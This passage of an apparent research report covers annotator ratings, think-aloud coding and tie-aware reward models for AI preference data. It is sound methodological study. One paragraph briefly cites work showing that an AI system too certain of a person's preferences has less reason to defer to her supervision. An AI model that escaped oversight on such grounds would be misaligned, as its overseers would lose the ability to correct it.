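| Priester and Petty, lists of traits | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Riketta | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The choice of formula makes little difference. Each index explains about a sixth to two fifths of the variation in felt conflict, so the feeling depends on more than the two ratings.

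The experiments with lists of traits come close to the relevant test because they varied the number of traits on both sides while keeping the sides balanced. On a scale from −4 to 4, each good trait raised people's impression of how friendly the person was by about 0.57 points, and each bad trait lowered it by about 0.62. Beyond the first two or three traits on the weaker side, each additional one raised felt ambivalence by about 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Going from four good and four bad traits to seven of each would therefore change the overall impression by less than 0.2 points but raise felt ambivalence by about one point. That is a modest rise for nearly twice as many traits, which suggests that felt conflict is a poor guide to how strong the reasons are.

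Reports of feeling conflicted also partly reflect uncertainty. When Priester and Petty gave people no conflicting traits, those who read only one trait felt more ambivalent than those who read several of the same kind. One explanation is that people with little information expect to learn something that conflicts with it. An annotator who knows nothing about a drug could report feeling conflicted for the same reason.

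Separate ratings partly avoid this problem. Riketta gave each student four traits, of which between none and all four were bad. The mix of traits explained 21% of the variation in Kaplan's index, which uses separate ratings, and 16% of the variation in answers to the direct questions. Gainous (2008), in *Ambivalence about Social Welfare*, compared both approaches in a telephone survey of 607 Florida voters. In theory, conflicting values and conflicting feelings about social groups should make people ambivalent about welfare. These conflicts predicted one measure based on separate ratings better than they predicted direct reports of mixed feelings. Gainous compares the direct question to asking patients for a diagnosis instead of their symptoms. Gainous's test assumes that the theory about what causes ambivalence is correct.

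### Two ratings for a comparison

Kaplan's method applies to one thing at a time, while an annotator compares two. The simplest adaptation would be to rate how good each reply is, but this would go wrong on the egg replies. Both are excellent, so an annotator might give each of them 9 out of 10 and appear to have strong reasons on both sides. She needs to rate the differences between them:

1. "Consider only the ways in which A is better than B. How strong a reason do they give you to prefer A?"
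2. "Now consider only the ways in which B is better than A. How strong a reason do they give you to prefer B?"
3. "Suppose the worse of the two replies is used. How bad would that be for the person who receives it, compared with the better one?"

Each answer was on a scale from 0 (none, or not bad at all) to 10. The first two ratings estimate the evidence on each side, which Flanigan and Si call s⁺ and s⁻. The sum of these two ratings corresponds to r, and their difference to κ.

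The following ratings are invented. For the two running examples, they are the weighted differences on honesty and kindness, converted to the new scale and rounded.

| Comparison | Reasons for the first | Reasons for the second | Smaller rating | Griffin index | Harm of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prognosis pair, equal weights | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
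| Prognosis pair, honesty weighted 0.75 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Lisbon or Barcelona | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Unknown drug dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The smaller rating, which is half of Kaplan's index, works better here than Griffin's formula. An annotator who has settled on the blunt reply still sees a real case for the comforting one, as her smaller rating of 3 shows. Griffin's formula subtracts the gap between the two ratings, so she gets the same score as someone comparing the egg replies. That score may describe how torn she feels, but it doesn't show that she sees a real case for both replies.

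The form needs a harm rating because people judge the strength of a reason relative to the subject. Better food is a strong reason to choose one city over another for a weekend, so the tourist's ratings look much like those for the dying patient until she says how little harm a wrong choice would do. The harm rating can also reveal missing information. If an annotator sees no reason for either reply but thinks the wrong one could do serious harm, she probably lacks a fact. This check will sometimes fail, since someone who doesn't know the dose may think "A could be right" and "B could be right" and give both replies a 6. The form should therefore keep a separate answer for people who need more information.

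Annotators should give the two ratings before they choose. Ratings given afterwards would have shifted towards the chosen reply, and would understate conflict where it is greatest. Rating first doesn't remove the problem completely, because Lee and Holyoak's other experiments found the same kind of shift after tasks that involved no choice. Rating first could also change which reply people pick. Developers can check for this by having a random half of annotators choose first.

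### Time, scales and invented reasons

Gainous warns that separate ratings make surveys longer and more expensive, and that the wording can confuse people. If the three questions take five seconds each, they add 15% to a comparison that takes 100 seconds. Developers could save money by asking them only about some comparisons. Choosing only those where the annotator had a slight preference would miss people who settled a painful conflict firmly, so developers should also include a random sample of all comparisons.

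People also use scales differently. One annotator's 3 may mean the same as another's 6, and some people avoid the ends of any scale. Lee and Holyoak corrected for this by measuring each person's ratings relative to that person's own average and spread. In annotation, this correction could mislead. If someone happened to judge only trivial pairs, it would stretch her largest ratings until they looked like strong reasons. A safer method is to give everyone the same few reference pairs, such as two identical replies, a correct reply and a dangerous one, and a candid reply and a comforting one. Developers can then compare each annotator's other ratings with their ratings of these pairs.

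A more serious objection is that people may invent reasons when asked for them. An annotator who must rate the case for B may feel that 0 is a lazy answer and enter 2. The pair of identical replies shows how often this happens, since any rating above 0 on that pair must be invented.

Ratings partly reflect the material being rated, at least when it is simple. In Riketta's experiment, positive ratings correlated at 0.56 with the number of good traits people had read about, and negative ratings correlated at 0.55 with the number of bad traits. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* notes that people are often more confident in their better choices, which suggests that they have some awareness of how they choose. But a list of traits makes the reasons obvious, while an annotator has to find them in two long replies.

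Developers can also ask annotators for some ratings twice. In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (2021), people rated 64 foods in two separate rounds before choosing between them. Stable ratings would not prove that the reasons affect choices, because someone may invent the same reason each time. Ratings that predicted another measure would be more convincing. When both sides of a pair are rated highly, a small improvement to one side should have little effect on annotators' choices, while a cue about honesty or kindness should have a strong effect.

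None of these studies used the three questions on pairs of AI replies. A direct test could use the matched conflict and near-indifferent pairs proposed for testing response time. If the questions work, the smaller of the two side ratings and the harm rating will both be clearly higher for the conflict pairs, while a single confidence rating will be about the same for both kinds of pair. If annotators rate two equally good explanations of how to boil an egg 5 on each side and 5 for harm, the questions are only measuring how different the texts look.

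## Think-aloud and written reasons

Annotators can state the reasons on each side instead of rating them. In a think-aloud study, people say their thoughts aloud while they choose, and researchers record and transcribe what they say. A cheaper method is to have people write down their reasons after choosing, as MultiPref's annotators already do. Coders then mark certain kinds of remark in each text, following a list of definitions called a codebook.

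Indifference and value conflict should sound different when people explain their judgments. Someone who is nearly indifferent between the egg replies should mention few reasons, all minor, and may remark that either reply would do. Someone who is torn over the replies to the dying patient should give strong reasons for both, go back and forth between them, and perhaps say that she dislikes having to choose. Her explanation would also show which values conflict, information that a rating can't provide.

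### Interviews about kidney allocation

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about who should get a kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of patients while thinking aloud. For the first pair, the interviewer chose two features the participant had just called relevant and made each favor a different patient. For example, one patient might have three dependents and one year on the waiting list, and the other no dependents and seven years. The other two pairs came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, where many people had changed their answers to those pairs.

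Some participants sounded torn. In one pair, a patient with a dependent would gain ten years of life, and a patient without dependents would gain twenty. One participant chose the first patient because ten years could let a child grow up before losing a parent, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Another found the same pair really difficult and settled on the patient who would live longer. A third thought the positives and negatives "cancel each other out" and went by time on the waiting list. That last remark is hard to interpret because the reasons cancel out in both of our running examples.

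Other choices were easy, even though the researchers had picked the pairs to be hard. One participant quickly chose a patient who had more dependents, a longer expected life and a healthier weight, and refused to consider the other patient's longer wait. Because this participant thought the wait was irrelevant, they had no conflict to resolve.

Flanigan and Si later coded the 20 transcripts for five markers of indecision:

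- explicit statements of difficulty, such as "I'm torn" or "it's close"
- self-correction
- extended back-and-forth between the options
- long hedging before a choice, such as "probably" or "I guess"
- discomfort with having to choose at all

They found markers in the transcripts of 18 participants, 8 of whom showed them on two or more of their three choices. The other 10 showed them on exactly one choice, so between 26 and 34 of the 60 comparisons contained a marker. This is good evidence that people often voice indecision when they have no button to record it.

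But most of these markers detect indecision in general. Someone comparing two replies about eggs could easily say "it's close" or "I guess". Discomfort points more clearly to conflict, although a person may also feel it because she doesn't want to decide anyone's fate. The interviews can't show how well the markers separate the two states, because no pair was meant to produce near-indifference.

### Coding reasons instead of hesitation

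A codebook for separating the two states should record what people say about the options. Coders could mark these items for each comparison:

- the strongest reason for each reply, and whether it is weak or strong
- any remark that the choice hardly matters
- any regret about what the chosen reply gives up
- any fact the speaker says she is missing
- any reluctance to be the one who decides

A reason would count as strong if the speaker treats it as enough to settle the matter or says that ignoring it would hurt someone. Strong reasons for both replies would indicate value conflict, even if the speaker then chooses firmly. Weak reasons and a remark that the choice hardly matters would indicate near-indifference. Coders should mark everything else as unclear, including silence, because a person who says only "the second one" may just not be talkative.

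Here is an invented transcript for the egg replies:

> "They both say about ten minutes. This one mentions that it depends on the egg. The other's a bit friendlier. I'm not sure. Maybe the first, I guess... no, the second. Either's fine, really."

And here is one for the replies to the dying patient:

> "This one tells him he has a few weeks. He asked, and he may have things to put in order, so he needs to know. But he's frightened, and reading that on a screen would be awful. The other one would comfort him, but it never answers him. I'm not sure. Maybe the first, I guess... no, the second. I hate keeping that from him, though."

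| Code | Egg replies | Replies to the dying patient |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit difficulty, hedging, self-correction | Yes | Yes |
| Extended back-and-forth | No | Yes |
| Strongest reason for the first reply | Weak: depends on the egg | Strong: he needs to know |
| Strongest reason for the second reply | Weak: friendlier | Strong: he is frightened |
| Says the choice hardly matters | Yes | No |
| Regrets what the choice gives up | No | Yes |
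| Result | Near-indifference | Value conflict |

Three of Flanigan and Si's markers appear in both transcripts. The back-and-forth appears only in the second, but near-indifferent replies could also contain it if they were worded differently enough. In that case, only the strength of the reasons would distinguish indifference from value conflict.

Deciding what counts as a strong reason takes judgment. The participant who expected to lose sleep clearly expressed regret and gave a strong reason to favor the patient with a dependent. But the participant gave no reason to favor the other patient in the quoted remark, so a coder would need the rest of the transcript before marking a value conflict.

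### Reasons people give afterwards

People can explain their choices fluently and still be wrong about what caused them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

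This is a serious problem for detecting near-indifference, because the stockings resemble the egg replies. An annotator asked why she chose one of two equal options may name a difference in quality that doesn't exist, and coders would then record it as a real reason.

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs, including the pair "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pair was meant to make them think of the brand Tide. Eight such cues raised the average frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead they said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

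Annotators would probably do the same with the value cues proposed for testing reversals. After judging a case about a doctor who hid a mistake, an annotator might choose the blunt reply and explain that the patient deserves the truth. She would be right that honesty matters to her, but she wouldn't know why it outweighed kindness on that occasion. For detecting value conflict, knowing that she values honesty is more important than knowing why it prevailed.

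Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their behaviour and instead infer plausible ones. On this account, explanations are accurate when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible, as honesty and kindness are in the patient's case. But an annotator who cares about neither value could still name both after reading the two replies.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, followed up this work with experiments on what they call choice blindness. People looked at two photographs of faces and picked the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed people the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

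A written justification may therefore support whichever reply the form shows as the winner. However, the experiments weaken claims about why someone chose as she did more than they weaken claims about conflict. If an annotator is torn between the replies to the patient, she already has strong reasons for the one she rejected, so she could defend it sincerely after a swap. Her defense would still be a poor explanation of her choice, but a fair description of one side of the conflict.

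Forms that ask only "Why did you prefer this reply?" collect reasons for just one side. Someone who struggled with the choice about the patient may write "more comforting" without mentioning the struggle. Asking for reasons to prefer each reply would help, although it also encourages people to invent them. As with separate ratings, including pairs of identical replies would show how often this happens.

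### Thoughts people speak while choosing

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the inaccurate reports came from asking people for information they had never paid attention to. In their model, short-term memory holds only a few items, perhaps four, and people can report reliably on what is in it. They distinguish three levels of report:

1. At Level 1, the person says words that are already in her mind.
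2. At Level 2, she first has to put something into words, such as an image.
3. At Level 3, she has to select, explain or infer something, which directs her attention to things she might otherwise have ignored.

Levels 1 and 2 should slow a person down slightly without changing the course of her thinking, but level 3 can change it. The prompt "Say whatever goes through your mind" calls for levels 1 and 2, while "explain why you prefer this reply" calls for level 3.

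The evidence mostly supports this distinction. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (2019) describes Fox, Ericsson and Best's (2011) meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found that thinking aloud did not affect performance when people only voiced their thoughts, but improved it when they also had to explain them. The method also works online, where most annotators would use it. *Tell Us What You Really Think* reports a study in which 201 people thought aloud, in person or online, while answering ten questions with tempting wrong answers, such as what place you are in after passing the runner in second place. Thinking aloud did not disrupt their performance.

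Stable performance on such tasks is limited evidence that thinking aloud leaves annotators' choices unchanged. The question about the race has a correct answer, but the prognosis pair doesn't, so thinking aloud could push annotators towards one reply without causing any measurable errors. Thinking aloud has also altered people's accuracy in choosing between two gambles, a task closer to annotation. Developers should have some annotators judge the same pairs in silence and check that the choice shares match.

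Asking people to give reasons is more likely to change their choices than asking them to say what they are thinking, because they may look for the option they can best defend instead of the best one. Keswani and colleagues' interviews mixed the two kinds of instruction. For the first pair, interviewers asked participants to share whatever was going on in their heads. For the other two, they asked participants to think out loud about their reasoning and encouraged them to justify their answers. Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview, two of them when asked why a patient's dependents mattered. The interview itself may therefore have caused some of the self-correction in the transcripts.

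The objections to verbal reports apply unevenly to the two methods:

| Problem | Speaking while choosing | Explaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out influences the person never noticed | Yes | Yes |
| Invents plausible causes | Mainly if asked to explain | Yes |
| Forgets what she was thinking | Little | Yes, more so after a delay |
| Defends a choice she didn't make | No, she hasn't chosen yet | Yes |
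| Changes the choice | Mainly if asked to explain | Not that one, but perhaps later ones |
| Slows the choice | Yes | No |

The limit in the first row applies to both methods. An annotator who chooses between two identical replies because of their position won't mention position, whether she writes her reasons or speaks her thoughts aloud. Ericsson and Simon also expect people to leave practised steps out of their reports, because those steps no longer pass through short-term memory. An annotator who has judged hundreds of medical replies might settle a familiar value conflict by habit and say very little, which is another reason not to code silence as indifference.

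When developers can only ask afterwards, Ericsson and Simon recommend asking about one specific choice immediately after a short task. They also consider a specific answer to an open question stronger evidence than a "yes" to a leading one. For example, an annotator who answers "What were you thinking?" by describing the patient's fear and his right to know gives better evidence of conflict than one who says "yes" to "Were you torn?"

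### Coding by language model

Flanigan and Si coded the kidney interviews once by hand and once with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model definitions of the five markers and required its answers in a fixed format. Their description of the coding does not report how often the two codings agreed, so the exercise shows that automated coding is feasible but not how accurate it is.

Raw agreement would be a misleading figure anyway if conflicts are rare. Suppose human coders find value conflict in 10 of 100 transcripts. A model that never reports conflict agrees with them 90% of the time. A second model reports 10 conflicts, 7 of them correctly, and agrees on 94%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

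κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

For the first model, chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0. For the second, it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so κ is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Developers should calculate kappa separately for each code, since a model may reliably identify remarks like "either's fine" but misjudge how strong a reason is. They also need the kappa between two human coders for comparison, because disagreement between people limits how closely a model can be expected to match them.

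The most important error to check for is coding the topic instead of what the annotator says. A model might code any conversation with a dying patient as a value conflict, for example. Developers could test for this by recording people as they compare two almost identical replies to the patient. If a speaker says either reply would do and the model still codes conflict, its codes can't be used to tell indifference from value conflict. Models may also mistake politeness for hedging, or count a repeated reason twice.

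Coding the transcripts probably costs far less than collecting the speech. At two minutes per transcript, a person would need 333 hours to code 10,000 transcripts. A model might process 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per transcript, including the instructions, for a total of 10 million tokens, or $50 at $5 per million. Keswani and colleagues paid each participant at least $20 for an interview with three comparisons, or nearly $7 per comparison, although the interviews covered other questions too.

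Developers could therefore record people thinking aloud on a small random sample of comparisons and ask for written reasons on a larger one. Human coders should check some of the model's coding in both samples. Checking 300 random transcripts would take ten hours, but if a tenth contain conflicts, only about 30 of the checked transcripts would have one. Checking extra transcripts that the model marked as conflicts would show how many of those are false alarms, but coders would still need the random check to find conflicts the model missed.

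## Reward models that separate ties from conflicts

After annotators report which comparisons left them torn and which hardly mattered, developers still have to turn those reports into something a reward model can learn from. An ordinary reward model gives each reply one score, so it cannot record that the replies to the dying patient differ greatly while the replies about eggs do not. Most richer models add an outcome for ties, and a few also add a separate one for conflict.

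### What happens to undecided answers

Developers who keep a single score can record an undecided answer as a tie, discard it, or force the annotator to choose. Any of the three may cause the trained system to settle a value conflict by accident.

A tie label teaches the reward model that the two scores are equal. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, worked out what this does to the trained system. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the AI system on comparisons directly. DPO uses the change in the system's own probabilities as the score. With p for a reply's probability after training, q for its probability before, and β for the strength of the penalty on drifting away from the starting system,

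score gap = β[log(p(A)/q(A)) − log(p(B)/q(B))]

If annotators choose each reply half the time, the ideal gap is zero, so the system keeps its starting preference between the replies, as it does with a reward model. Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage because tied pairs keep the system from drifting too far during training. Their point is fair in the eggs example, where annotators are indifferent, but not in the dying patient example, where their values conflict.

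Discarding undecided answers is common. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who trained with DPO on pairs where one response was clearly better and discarded pairs of similar responses. Chen and colleagues found that training only on clear pairs produced strong preferences even between responses of nearly equal quality. They had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. After training on clear pairs only, the system gave most new tied pairs a preference probability near 0 or 1.

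Discarding conflicts could have a similar effect. If friendlier replies won most of the remaining everyday comparisons, the system might learn to comfort the dying patient too, although no annotator had endorsed that choice.

Forcing a choice creates a different problem. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a person who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the system that learns from her. She may choose at random each time she sees the pair, and so reverse herself. Her apparent preferences then break two standard rules:

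- **Asymmetry.** Nobody prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Negative transitivity.** If she doesn't prefer A+ to B, and doesn't prefer B to A, then she doesn't prefer A+ to A.

The second rule is unfair to her because she can break it without making a mistake, as the small-improvement test shows. Let A be the blunt reply, A+ the same reply with a typo corrected, and B the comforting reply. She breaks the rule because she can't choose between A+ and B, or between B and A, but obviously prefers A+ to A.

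How rational a person looks could affect how much an AI system defers to her. Benavoli and colleagues study an assistance game, in which a system learns a person's preferences from her choices and can then act or leave the decision to her. Earlier work on this game found that a system has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what she wants and correctly treats her as irrational. Benavoli and colleagues proved that when a person's rationality is limited, the system will remain under her supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about her preferences, and a reward model with one number per reply doesn't represent that uncertainty.

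### Models with an outcome for ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties more than fifty years ago. Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, assumes that judges cannot perceive very small differences and declare a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. If d is the score gap and ν is at least 1,

P(A) = 1/(1 + ν exp(−d))  and  P(B) = 1/(1 + ν exp(d))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. A larger ν means a higher threshold and more ties. Davidson's version, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of the two preferences:

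P(tie) = 2ν/(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν)

Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in the first model and 1 in the second, so that equally good options tie half the time. With those values, the models predict these tie rates:

| Score gap | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 42% | 47% |
| 3 | 11% | 30% |

Like the Bradley-Terry model, both models use only the gap. Both running examples have a gap of zero, so the models predict the same tie rate for them. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that researchers developed these models for data where ties are a minority outcome and mean that two competitors are nearly equal. The models will also treat a torn annotator's "tie" as a sign that the two options are nearly equal.

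Tie models do correct another error. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) considers the case where people's judgments follow the Rao-Kupper model but the form doesn't allow ties, and assumes that people pick at random whenever they would have declared a tie. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those answers underestimates every nonzero reward gap. With ν = 3, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.77 and a true gap of 3 to 2.54. The underestimate can approach log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), about 0.51 here, but never exceeds it.

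The assumption that people pick at random is doubtful, since many people who asked for a coin flip in the kidney study seem to have leaned towards one patient. If annotators also lean towards one option, forced answers shrink the gaps less than this result implies. The correction also doesn't help with the running examples, because it leaves a gap of zero at zero.

Both papers found that tie models help in training. When Chen and colleagues added tied pairs to ordinary DPO, the quality of translations and summaries fell. With either tie model, quality stayed about the same as without the tied pairs, and the system stayed closer to its starting point. The tie models also reduced the spread of the system's score gaps on new tied pairs. At the weakest penalty they tested, the standard deviation of these gaps was 13.2 after ordinary DPO without ties, 4.8 with ties, and 1.3 after DPO with the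 Rao-Kupper model.

But no person labelled any of these ties. Chen and colleagues built theirs from automatic scores. Liu and colleagues had language models add tie labels to an existing dataset, and they call the lack of human tie labels their main limitation. The experiments show that a system can learn to treat two outputs as equally good, but not what human annotators mean when they report a tie.

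### Predicting a range of scores

Very different pairs can score zero, even in real data. Liu and colleagues list examples from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons released by Anthropic, for which another team had trained ten reward models. In one, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both replies ask what kind of running or program the user wants. In another, a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One reply lists themes such as the temptations of London, and the other talks about poverty and family life in today's society. The average gap across the ten models was about zero for both pairs. Liu and colleagues offer both as likely ties, but the choice between replies seems unimportant only in the running example.

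A reward model could instead predict a distribution of scores for each reply. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a general model of this kind and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of it. To see what the distributions could add, suppose that each score follows a normal curve, independent of the other, with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

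P(A chosen) = Φ((m(A) − m(B))/√(s(A)² + s(B)²))

If the means are equal, A beats B 50% of the time whatever the standard deviations are. Comparisons between A and B alone therefore can't show how wide the distributions are, but comparisons with other replies can. Suppose a third reply is 2 points worse on average and has a standard deviation of 0.5. A reply with the same standard deviation beats it 99.8% of the time, while a reply with a standard deviation of 3 beats it only about 75% of the time. A 75% result could also come from a narrow distribution with a mean slightly above the third reply's, so it takes comparisons with several other replies to separate the two explanations.

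Even then, a wide distribution for each reply isn't evidence of conflict between them. Suppose again that an annotator's weight on honesty, w, varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, with 2 − w left for kindness. If the blunt reply has 3 points of honesty and the comforting one 3 points of kindness, both scores range from 1.5 to 4.5. A near copy of the blunt reply has the same wide range, but its score rises and falls with the original's, so it hardly matters which of those two the patient gets.

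| Pair | Standard deviation of the gap if the scores were independent | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt reply and its near copy | 1.22 | About 0 |
| Blunt reply and comforting reply | 1.22 | 1.73 |

A model that treats the two scores as independent can't tell these pairs apart, and would find conflict wherever the topic is difficult. It needs to predict the distribution of the gap between the scores.

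A wide distribution for the gap can come from disagreement between annotators rather than conflict within one. Drago and colleagues cite a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues about hidden context, which includes both different annotators and different criteria. When the data omits this context, a Bradley-Terry model in effect ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that favors replies that beat many alternatives when all contexts are pooled. Predicting a distribution can reveal that context is missing, but not whether the missing variable is the annotator or the value she had in mind. To find out, developers would have to tell the model who gave each answer.

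Too little training data can also widen the range. The ten reward models disagreed more about the *Oliver Twist* pair than about the running pair, with standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.22. That could reflect a real trade-off in the data, or the models may have been trained on too few similar examples. More data should reduce disagreement caused by too few examples, but not necessarily disagreement caused by a real trade-off.

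### An outcome for incomparability

Drago and colleagues go further and let the annotator answer that two options are incomparable. Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each option a separate value on each objective, such as honesty and kindness. Each of the four possible answers then gets a score based on the differences between the options:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The first is better | Half the sum of the differences |
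| The second is better | Minus half the sum of the differences |
| They are equal | α |
| They are incomparable | γ × spread + β |

The spread is the square root of the sum of the squared distances between each difference and the average difference. The constants α and β describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ describes how sensitive she is to conflict. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores, as in the rules that McElfresh and colleagues fitted to coin flips. With only one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to Davidson's.

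Let α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1. In the paraphrase pair, the differences are 0.1 and −0.1, so their sum is 0 and their spread is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. The scores are 0 for each preference, 1 for "equal" and 0.14 for "incomparable", and their exponentials are 1, 1, 2.72 and 1.15. Dividing by the total gives a 46% chance of "equal" and a 20% chance of "incomparable". In the prognosis pair, the sum is also 0, but the spread is √(3² + 3²), or 4.24, and its exponential is about 70. The chance of "equal" falls to 4%, and that of "incomparable" rises to 94%. The two preferences are equally likely within each pair, so the model separates near-indifference from value conflict at the same choice share, which none of the tie models can do.

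However, γ = 1 gives bad results in other cases. Suppose one reply is 3 points more honest than another and equally kind. The more honest reply is worse on neither value, but the differences of 3 and 0 have a spread of 2.12, so the model predicts that the annotator will most likely call the replies incomparable.

| Differences on honesty and kindness | γ | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
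|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 1 | 17% | 17% | 46% | 20% |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.5 | 17% | 17% | 47% | 19% |
| 3 and −3 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| 3 and −3 | 0.5 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |
| 3 and 0 | 1 | 28% | 1% | 17% | 53% |
| 3 and 0 | 0.5 | 43% | 2% | 26% | 28% |

Drago and colleagues show that with two objectives, γ must be below about 0.71 to guarantee that a preference is more likely than "incomparable" whenever one option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. With three objectives, γ must lie between about 0.31 and 0.61 to meet this condition and the model's basic requirements. With four or more, no value works. This seriously limits the model's use for AI replies, since annotators can easily care about accuracy, kindness, length and safety at once. The problem arises because the spread measures how unequal the advantages are, not whether they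 point in opposite directions. Flanigan and Si's framework avoids this by adding up the evidence for each option separately, so a reply with nothing against it always wins if the evidence for it is strong enough.

### Why the model is harder to train

Drago and colleagues set three basic requirements for any model with these four answers. If one option is far better on every objective, the most likely answer must be that it is better. If the options don't differ on any objective, the most likely answer must be "equal". If each option is far better on some objective, the most likely answer must be "incomparable". They prove that with two or more objectives, no model can meet these requirements and also have a convex loss.

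A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest point. If a loss has several valleys, the algorithm can get stuck in the wrong one. Convexity also means that the loss midway between two points is never higher than the average of the losses at those points.

Suppose an annotator calls two replies incomparable. Differences of (3, −3) and (−3, 3) both explain her answer well, because it doesn't show which reply is the honest one. At their midpoint, (0, 0), "equal" should be the most likely answer and "incomparable" is usually unlikely. The loss is therefore low near both pairs and higher between them.

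A model could try to avoid the hill by making "incomparable" equally likely all along the line between the two points. The proof rules this out as follows:

1. Far out in both directions, "incomparable" must be the most likely of the four answers, so its probability there is more than 1/4. A convex loss that levels off in both directions must be flat, so "incomparable" has the same probability, p, everywhere on the line.
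2. At the midpoint, "equal" must be more likely than "incomparable", so p is less than 1/2.
3. If the probability of "equal" stayed above zero far out in some direction, convexity would prevent it from falling in that direction. It would then be at least as high there as at the midpoint, and so above p, which contradicts the first step. So it must fall to zero in both directions.
4. Far out, the two preferences therefore share the remaining 1 − p. Each is less likely than "incomparable", so each has a probability of at least 1 − 2p, which is above zero. By the reasoning in the first step, both must also be constant along the line.
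5. With the other three answers constant, "equal" must be constant too. It is zero far out, so it is zero at the midpoint, where it was supposed to be the most likely answer.

This result matters less to developers of language models than it may seem, because a neural network's scores depend on its weights in a complicated way, and its loss already has many local minima even with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. The result matters more for the guarantees that Drago and colleagues prove for simpler models. If training stops at the wrong local minimum, their bound on the error includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data and that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the data where the extra answer is most useful. For two objectives, they give a procedure that avoids this term by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they leave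 the case of three objectives open.

The guarantees also rely on several assumptions:

- **The number of objectives is known.** Developers would have to decide in advance how many values matter. Drago and colleagues suggest that they could instead try several numbers and see which predicts new answers best.
- **Values depend on known features in a simple way.** Each objective is a weighted sum of features that the developers have already measured.
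- **Conflict causes the "incomparable" answers.** Drago and colleagues set aside other causes, such as missing information. If someone can't compare two replies because she doesn't know the right dose, the model will wrongly infer that they differ on opposing values.

Even with perfect data, the model can't learn the size of a conflict and γ separately, because a person with large differences and a low sensitivity to conflict gives the same answers as one with small differences and a high sensitivity. Apart from this ambiguity, the model can recover both objectives when there are two, but it can't label them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers. The model might correctly learn that there is a conflict between the replies to the patient, but not that it is between honesty and kindness.

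Drago and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated agent on a 5 × 5 grid, using 5,000 comparisons from an artificial expert that followed their model exactly. When the goals were to reach a target square and to reach the top row, the model recovered both well. When they added the goal of avoiding obstacles, the model assigned part of the obstacle penalty to the other two goals.

### Simulated people who can say they are undecided

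Flanigan and Si used simulations to measure what developers lose by forcing answers and what they gain by allowing undecided ones. In each simulated decision, a rule chose one of five candidates, each described by five features. Weights on the features represented a person's priorities, and a learning algorithm estimated these weights from her comparisons of two candidates at a time. The algorithm used active learning, selecting each question based on how informative the answer was likely to be. They repeated every test with 40 random sets of weights.

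In the first experiment, people had to choose even when they were indifferent or conflicted, and the learner assumed that they always followed the Bradley-Terry model. When people did follow it, the learner recovered the weights almost perfectly. When undecided people chose by another method, the error in the weights was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. The next table shows how much worse the learned rule's choices were, as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst available choices.

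| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important feature that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

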